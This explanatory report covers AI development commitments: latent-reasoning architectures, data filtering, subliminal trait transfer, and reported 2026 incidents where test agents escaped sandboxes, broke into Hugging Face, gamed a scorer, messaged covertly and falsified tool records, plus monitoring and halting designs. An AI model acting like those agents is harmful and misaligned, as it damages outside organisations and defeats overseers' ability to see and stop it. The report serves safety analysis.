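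People disagree about how many consecutive operations a model can safely perform without passing through readable words. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000. GPT-3 performs about 400 per token, so it could loop 250 times within this limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objected that a limit achieves little unless it is very low. His objection is more persuasive for safety, because a model may need only enough hidden reasoning to fake the record of what its tools did, which could then let it do the rest of its plan unobserved.

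Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried less about Astra's present depth than about how easily OpenAI could increase it. The company might have set the number of loops low for now and be able to raise it later. Huginn, a small research model, is a precedent, since it trained with up to 32 loops and could make use of 64 afterwards. However, the largest published looped model uses only two, according to a literature summary that the forum post's author obtained from an AI model and had mostly not checked. If many loops turn out to be inefficient in large models, developers will have little reason to add more.

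The reasoning of ordinary models isn't fully readable either. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can already do some reasoning without any meaningful text, though nobody trained them specifically to do so. Choosing to use loops therefore adds to a problem that companies would have anyway as their models grow.

A company that loses the text could try to read the activations instead. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property in them, or use a decoder that turns them into words. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) tested a compact reader that predicts which of four answers a model will eventually give. The reader came close to the accuracy of a decoder that produces words, with 648 times less computation. But the test used a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current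 standards, and choosing among four known answers is much easier than noticing a plan nobody expected.

These methods don't yet replace readable reasoning, which some safety cases may depend on. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that such cases require either models that keep reasoning in a form people can monitor or a second model that translates the reasoning into text.

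How hard the choice is to reverse depends on what the company wants to change. If the loop count is adjustable, the company can lower it without new training, though the model may perform worse. Replacing the looped layers with ordinary ones would probably mean repeating much of pre-training, because the weights were trained to work in a loop. Korbak and colleagues recommend that a company document its reasons if it deploys a model with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor.

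### Filtering dangerous material from pre-training data

Data filtering is a safeguard that a company must apply before training, and a company that skips it may be unable to add an equally strong one later. Training a finished model to refuse questions about biological weapons leaves most of the underlying knowledge in its weights. Someone with access to the weights can recover that knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Existing defences against this usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

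In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning weapons knowledge by filtering their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. Because real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to work with, they instead used an expert-written multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology.

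The filter first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pre-training collection, go straight into the training data. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the language model and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
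|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, choosing among visible answers | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology questions, rating each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

When it couldn't compare the answers, the strictly filtered model did no better on the biology questions than guessing, which would give about 25%. Its general knowledge score fell by less than two points, and the scores of some more gently filtered models barely fell at all.

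O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened those later defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

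A filtered model could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it, so a model with a search tool may get back what the filter removed. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to be able to recognise toxic text to avoid it. It is unclear whether the results hold for frontier models, since the experiments used small models and measured only answers to test questions.

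The paper gives enough detail to compare the compute needed to change the filter before and after pre-training. Training these models took about 8.32 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, that comes to 3.14 × 10^22 operations. Building the two-step filter and running it over all the data took 2.62 × 10^20.

| Time of the change | Work required | Operations |
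|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Build a new filter and apply it | 2.62 × 10^20 |
| After pre-training | Build a new filter, apply it and train again | 3.17 × 10^22 |

The same change takes about 121 times as much compute after pre-training. If the team only has to rerun the filter's existing components, the early change takes 7.7 × 10^19 operations and the ratio is about 410.

The gap widens for larger models, because the work of filtering grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model. The hypothetical model in the scaling-law example has 262 billion parameters and is trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. If the same filter sent the same share of documents to its second step, building and running it would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and training the model would take about 1.5 × 10^25. Changing the filter after training, and so having to train again, would take roughly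 13,000 times as much computation as changing it before.

A company can sometimes fix part of the problem by repeating only the last phase of training. O'Brien and colleagues added the last 50 billion tokens in a separate phase, and repeating only that phase would take about an eleventh of the computation. This would help if the dangerous text came in that phase, but it would not remove what the model had learned earlier. A filter that was too strict is easier to correct than one that was too loose, because the company can train the model further on the missing text or give trusted users a version that can look it up. If the filter was too loose, the company has to train again or rely on defences that an attacker with the weights can remove.

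### Training on another model's outputs

Companies often train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text, so removing outputs that look harmful is sensible but may not be enough.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to behave badly from examples of insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with sinister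 associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Call the shared weights θ, and suppose the teacher's later training has changed them by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by δ:

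δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. The subject of the text affects only J, which is why a student trained on lists of numbers can acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would depend on those weights differently, and the argument would no longer hold.

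The experimental results were consistent with this. Traits generally did not pass between models from different families, or when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they started from the same initial weights.

The calculation covers a single small step, and the students in the experiments learned only from one teacher's output. It is unclear how strong the effect would be in a large dataset from many sources. Still, the conditions for it are common inside a company, where teacher and student models often come from the same family.

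The company can prevent the effect with little effort by testing the teacher model for bad behaviour before it generates any data, or by choosing a teacher from another model family. Undoing the effect is harder because a filter can't identify the affected text. If the company recorded which model wrote each document and used the text only in fine-tuning, it can discard that teacher's documents and return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them. If the text went into pre-training, the company may have to train the model again.

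### Whether retraining removes the problem

The main objection to treating early choices as commitments is that frontier companies replace their models often. A poor filter or architecture would last for only one generation, because the next model could start from new weights with a better design. The company was going to pay for that training run anyway, so the full cost of retraining shouldn't be counted as the cost of correcting the mistake. On this view, the factor of 121 in the filter example applies only to a company that can't wait for its next model.

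Companies often reuse the base model, the product of pre-training, from one generation to the next. If each generation started from scratch, the objection would be decisive. Kaplan reported nearly equal losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, as one would expect if they shared a base model, though this doesn't prove that they do. A new name and much better results can therefore hide the fact that a model still depends on an old decision about data or architecture.

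Data and reward models can also outlast the model they were made for. Text from one generation of models helps train the next, so an unwanted trait could survive after the model that first had it is retired. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained from entirely new weights can still face pressure on its chain of thought from reward models that reflect ratings of visible reasoning, and from training tasks that engineers repaired with the help of a monitor.

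Code and staff habits are harder to measure. Once engineers have written fast software for a looped architecture, going back to an ordinary one means giving up some of that work. People also get used to a design and stop asking whether it is acceptable. Several experts Kahn interviewed about Astra were less concerned about the model itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. These concerns are plausible, but so far they are predictions about how companies will behave.

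Many early choices remain easy to undo. Researchers can change a filter before the run starts, rewrite a monitor's instructions, or abandon a bad reward after one RL experiment if they kept the earlier checkpoint. Strict rules could also prevent useful changes. Korbak and colleagues would let a company accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment, and they warn that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

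Datasets, reward models and base models that several teams reuse are harder to replace. If the company records where each came from, a later team that finds a problem will at least know what to change.

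## Harm caused during training experiments and tests

A flawed dataset or reward model can stay in use for a long time before it hurts anyone, but research with a strong AI agent can do harm within days. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a release review would not have prevented the break-in.

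### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

OpenAI calls this model Internal Model 1. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), only a few staff used it, all for research. The other model involved was Sol, which customers could already use, but OpenAI ran it in these tests without its usual safeguards.

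The first signs appeared during training in May. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because they required files that the agent had no permitted way to reach. On 12 May, an agent looking for such a file left a note on a package server, an internal service that supplies agents with approved software. Other agents found the note and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the server. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

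An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down, and staff found that agents had obtained administrator rights. They revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

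The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. On 8 July, less than two days after the replacement server went online, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents:

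- ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face
- took credentials for its cloud accounts, code and internal messaging
- downloaded four private code repositories
- copied private test data, some of which they put in public datasets

OpenAI's models went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI describes its agents' access to third parties other than Hugging Face as limited.

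Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI staff connected the two cases on 20 July, and the company made the incident public the next day.

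Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But an outside company lost control of parts of its production systems because of an internal test, which is serious harm. The damage might have been much worse if the agents had been seeking something more valuable than help with a test.

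### What the investigators concluded

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research also examined the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, but they wrote that they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier training runs or check OpenAI's account.

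Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack picked up, more than 90% quickly joined in. Those that joined recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but helped anyway. OpenAI also found some agents that refused.

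The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI also describes the agents' misunderstanding, but puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

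The two accounts also seem to disagree about the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of tool use in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The accounts may refer to different records, but OpenAI should clarify whether they do, since its new safeguards depend heavily on reading such logs.

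OpenAI examined the training and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one run that contributed to Internal Model 1. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, so training reinforced what it had done. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that this behaviour grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

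These findings, from a retrospective review, suggest that an experiment in persistence and collaboration had side effects that staff didn't measure at the time and that carried over into a later test. They do not establish how much the training contributed to the attack.

### Which safeguards were missing

ExploitGym measures what a model can do without restrictions, so OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. This was reasonable because leaving them on would have made the models seem less capable than they were.

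The agents also ran without the usual system prompt, which contains standing instructions for how a model should behave. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, was off too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, though a monitor that only watches an agent would not have affected the measurement.

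In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs because these could give a strong model access to tools and sensitive systems. OpenAI's technical report describes the earlier focus more narrowly, as internal coding rather than research. The ExploitGym runs fell outside that focus under either description.

This approach ranked agents by the access OpenAI intended them to have. An agent in a sealed test therefore seemed less dangerous than a coding assistant that could read the company's code, but the test agent escaped and gained access that nobody had planned. A better approach would also rank agents by what they could reach if a barrier failed.

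Better monitoring would have solved only part of the problem. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but let the run continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by models under test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the basic facts about all three, but not when the break-ins were detected. OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, which Business Today and IT之家 described.

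| Incident in 2026 | Stage | Safeguard missing | Consequence | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Cybersecurity test of a research model and Sol | Production safeguards and chain-of-thought monitoring | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems | 11 days after agents reached the internet |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Evaluation runs | Effective isolation from outside systems | Break-ins at three organisations | Not given; staff found them by reviewing 141,000 runs |
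| Meta, reported 5 August | Cybersecurity test by the firm Irregular | Isolation from the internet | Break-in at one company | Not given |
| Google, May | Cybersecurity test | Effective isolation from outside systems | Break-ins at three companies | Not given; Google disclosed them on 18 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training run | Complete isolation from the internet | Limited internet access and an 11-day halt to training and testing of its strongest models | Within 15 minutes |

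For Anthropic and Google, the missing safeguard follows from the outcome, since a properly isolated model could not have reached another organisation.

Google's case also suggests that an agent can do this kind of harm without being as skilled as Internal Model 1. Its Gemini model guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. A rule that covered only the models most capable of hacking could therefore miss some dangerous tests.

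By Anthropic's figures, one run in 47,000 led to a break-in, if each of the three break-ins came from a single run. At that rate, a company that carries out 141,000 runs has a 95% chance of at least one break-in (1 − e^−3 ≈ 0.95). The true rate could be quite different, because several runs may have attacked the same organisation, but a risk that looks negligible for one run can still make a break-in nearly certain over a year of testing.

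Other incidents may not have come to light. Google disclosed its break-ins only after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, and victims can't always tell who attacked them. The research lab Transluce reported that attempts to hack a Canadian government website resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Containing and monitoring research agents

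After the July incident, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from generating output in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also removed the package server from the environment where the agents had run.

OpenAI designed the new system on the assumption that an agent will sometimes compromise one part of it. The virtual machine that runs high-risk code has its own network controls, separate from those around the cluster, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. This is a considerable improvement on the earlier system, in which agents without internet access could still use a shared service that had it. OpenAI had accepted that weakness because agents needed to install software, which is now somewhat less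 convenient for its researchers.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring has four layers, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* described:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activations. They produce many false alarms, and OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
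2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Activity from frontier RL runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer. Elsewhere, the random 5% sample is a safeguard against behaviour that the probes don't detect. If the probes miss a behaviour completely and it occurs in n separate pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% for one piece and about 90% for 45. The sample would almost certainly have included something from a message board with 70,000 entries, but it would probably miss an agent that did one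 harmful thing and stopped.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute that monitoring requires. The 20% is a share of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, not of all the company's computing. If inference made up 70% of the compute in an RL run, for example, monitoring all of that inference would add 14% to the run's total.

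Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, an agent may have up to an hour before staff stop it. On 11 July, an agent got secret information from Hugging Face's servers three minutes after uploading a malicious dataset, and the stolen credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. The rule is therefore useful only if the monitors detect an escape well before the agent finds a target. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

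OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, on 9 November. Every job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before producing more output. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused by default. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. Raj reported that OpenAI put the control in this central software because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to be a reliable place for it.

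A central register should also help staff find everything that is running. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with Internal Model 1's family of models. They then found another checkpoint, which they shut down on 29 July.

Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that the research program may keep running without the model. Stolen credentials also remain usable until someone revokes them. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. CIOL also noted that OpenAI had published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it had used Control Room or how many stops had followed false alarms.

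### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Staff would have had plenty of time to stop the test.

The result depends on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's technical timeline puts the first outside connection just after midnight on 8 July and the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. An alert 30 minutes after the connection would have come far more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, such as one on the night of 9 July, which fits its figures better.

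A more serious limitation is hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed past training and tests, it improved its monitors' ability to find the types of behaviour seen in the July attack. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, the replay tested them on an incident that had helped to shape them. Their passing is reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch an attack that looks different. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says that how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question.

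Recorded agents also can't react to being watched. In July, agents wrote openly about stolen credentials and whether their actions were authorised. The same monitors would have less evidence if a model wrote down less of its reasoning, as Astra sometimes does.

A replay also does not test the people who receive the alert. Suppose a monitor reviews a million sessions, ten of them dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, staff will have to find nine real alerts among about a thousand false ones. With so many false alerts, they could easily dismiss a real one, as they did in June with far less to sort through. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI noted that nobody had published an independent validation.

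The September incident is better evidence because the monitors had to detect an escape during a live training run, and OpenAI did not know the outcome in advance. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one case, and the model had already reached the internet, but the response was much faster than 11 days.

### Were these just configuration errors?

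One can reasonably argue that these incidents reveal little about exploratory research itself. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's test, and OpenAI's September incident also began with a network configuration error. OpenAI did not intend to include impossible tasks in its training, and it described the July attack as the result of a rare combination of events. On this view, companies should set up their tests properly and otherwise leave researchers alone. None of the incidents involved comparing data mixes or learning rates on small models, so they give no reason to restrict that work.

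However, OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July attack, so more than a configuration error was involved. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws in third-party software. After staff fixed the flaws they knew of, the agents found others in less than two days. Large computer systems always contain some mistakes, and a persistent agent will look for them, but the same mistakes do no harm in an experiment where the model only predicts text.

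A configuration error also doesn't explain why agents carried on after recognising that they were attacking an outside company. OpenAI evidently considers the models' behaviour part of the problem, since it now trains them to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations of whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

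Running a strong agent with tools is therefore a safety-critical commitment, even for exploratory research with no planned release, because the agent can do serious harm before anyone reviews the result. Better test design would reduce the risk, but only partly. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented most of the trouble. But staff can't always tell an impossible task from one that no model has solved yet, and they need very hard tasks to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

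## The decision to start, continue or halt a large training run

In a large RL run, agents may attempt tasks millions of times, so even a small risk per attempt adds up. A large pre-training run produces weights worth stealing, even though it involves no agents. The company can avoid these risks by not starting a run, but once it has started one, it can only keep deciding whether to continue or halt.

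### How a plan becomes a run

Exploratory research often turns gradually into a commitment to build a particular model. The company reserves a cluster of chips for several months, so other teams can't plan to use it. It moves engineers off their own projects to prepare the data and keep the run going. At some point the researchers have to stop improving the recipe, because changing the architecture or the data mix halfway through may mean starting again. The company also sets a date, and the people who plan products, sales and data centres begin to rely on it.

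The company can still cancel after any of these steps, but each one makes a delay more expensive. Suppose it has reserved 50,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5. If the chips sit idle for six weeks, the company loses 50,000 × $2 × 24 × 42, or about $101 million. In practice it would use most of the chips for other research, so it would mainly lose time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

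A reviewer who objects two days before a large training run starts is asking for much more than one who objects while researchers are still discussing the recipe. This is a good reason to review the plan before the company sets a start date, even if final approval has to wait for later tests.

Companies publish little about who approves large training runs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes an approval procedure involving the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, but presents it as a way to deploy models safely. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases are more specific about training, since they identify the managers who can block an RL run.

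### Rules on development at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A safety framework can restrict development as well as release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies' policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient to manage the risks. The policies differ in what triggers action and how clearly they identify who must act.

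The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so a company could follow the framework closely and still have incidents of that kind. OpenAI says its other safety measures address lesser harms.

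Rules about release aren't enough, because a model could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement without being released. A model is at this level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a superhuman research agent. Another would be progress equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. If OpenAI relied on the second sign, it would recognise the danger only after months of the acceleration that the rule is meant to control.

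*All the lab's AI safety plans* compared the policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025. Anthropic required a written case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Google DeepMind used alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous, and required a response plan once a model reached one.

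| Policy | Trigger | Required safeguard | Who decides | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An existing route to severe harm becomes significantly more dangerous | Security controls during development, further safeguards before deployment | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The rule holds back deployment and lets training continue |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new route to severe harm opens | Sufficient safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | The same people, with oversight by a board committee | OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
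| Anthropic, 2025 | A model reaches a capability threshold | For misalignment, a written case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its members | The policy set conditions for a halt |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches an alert threshold | A response plan | Internal safety and compliance councils | The policy set conditions for a halt |

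Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's policy named its councils only as examples of bodies that might approve a plan, so outsiders can't tell which body would decide in a particular case.

The rule for OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest in the table, but OpenAI itself decides when the evidence for a Critical ability is strong enough to apply the rule, and it writes the specification that ends the halt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little here because its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

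In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* so that its safeguards would cover training and deployment together. The following month it published guidelines for the largest RL runs.

### What a safety case for training contains

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries and traditionally concern whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. This is harder because a training team has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas an engineer arguing that an aircraft is safe can inspect the finished aircraft.

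OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve. In its guidelines, OpenAI therefore describes what a safety case should include but does not claim that it can already write a complete one.

The first of three safeguards in the technical part is alignment training. OpenAI wants agents and people to look for flawed tasks in the training data, because agents learn to cheat when trained on tasks that allow it. Staff should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate that would block the run, according to The Indian Express.

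Containment means the sandboxes and the research systems around them. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack both, after a safety analysis. It also recommends testing every service that a model could reach in training, such as a stored copy of web pages. The company should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, in case an agent tries to falsify its own record.

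Monitoring must catch nearly all cases of known kinds of misbehaviour (high recall), even if that means more false alarms. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. This clearly improves on the August procedure, which depended on staff to pause the work.

The fullest account of the operational rules comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by a Chinese financial news site. They work roughly as follows:

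1. The team planning the run writes the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
3. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new discovery undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company pauses every run that relies on it.

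The senior person in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Internal overseers, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims.

After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to find out how training produced the behaviour. They can remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears (an ablation), or run the model again from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. Staff can ask for the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. If its model has harmed an outsider, OpenAI should notify them as soon as possible. It should also publish its findings when the investigation ends. If the company had followed these rules in June 2026, the staff who found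 agents using a package server as a message board would probably have had to stop the test.

The individual veto is valuable because one doubtful manager can stop a run without persuading the others. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes extending the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that it doesn't depend on one level of management. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which is sensible because a blocked attempt shows that the alignment part of the case has failed. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe.

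A more immediate problem is that the guidelines cover RL but not pre-training, internal deployment or external deployment. OpenAI could therefore pre-train a much larger model without writing this kind of safety case, even though the finished weights would already be a target for thieves.

### What a clean small run can prove

Part of the evidence in a safety case has to come from smaller runs. Suppose staff run 1,000 independent trials of an agent, and it never tries to leave its sandbox. If p is the chance of an attempt in each trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

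(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, so the same shortcut works for any large number of trials. If the large run has 10 million episodes, each an attempt at one task, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the company can't learn that from the small test.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million episodes |
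|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To lower the bound to one expected failure, the company would need three times as many failure-free trials as the run has episodes.

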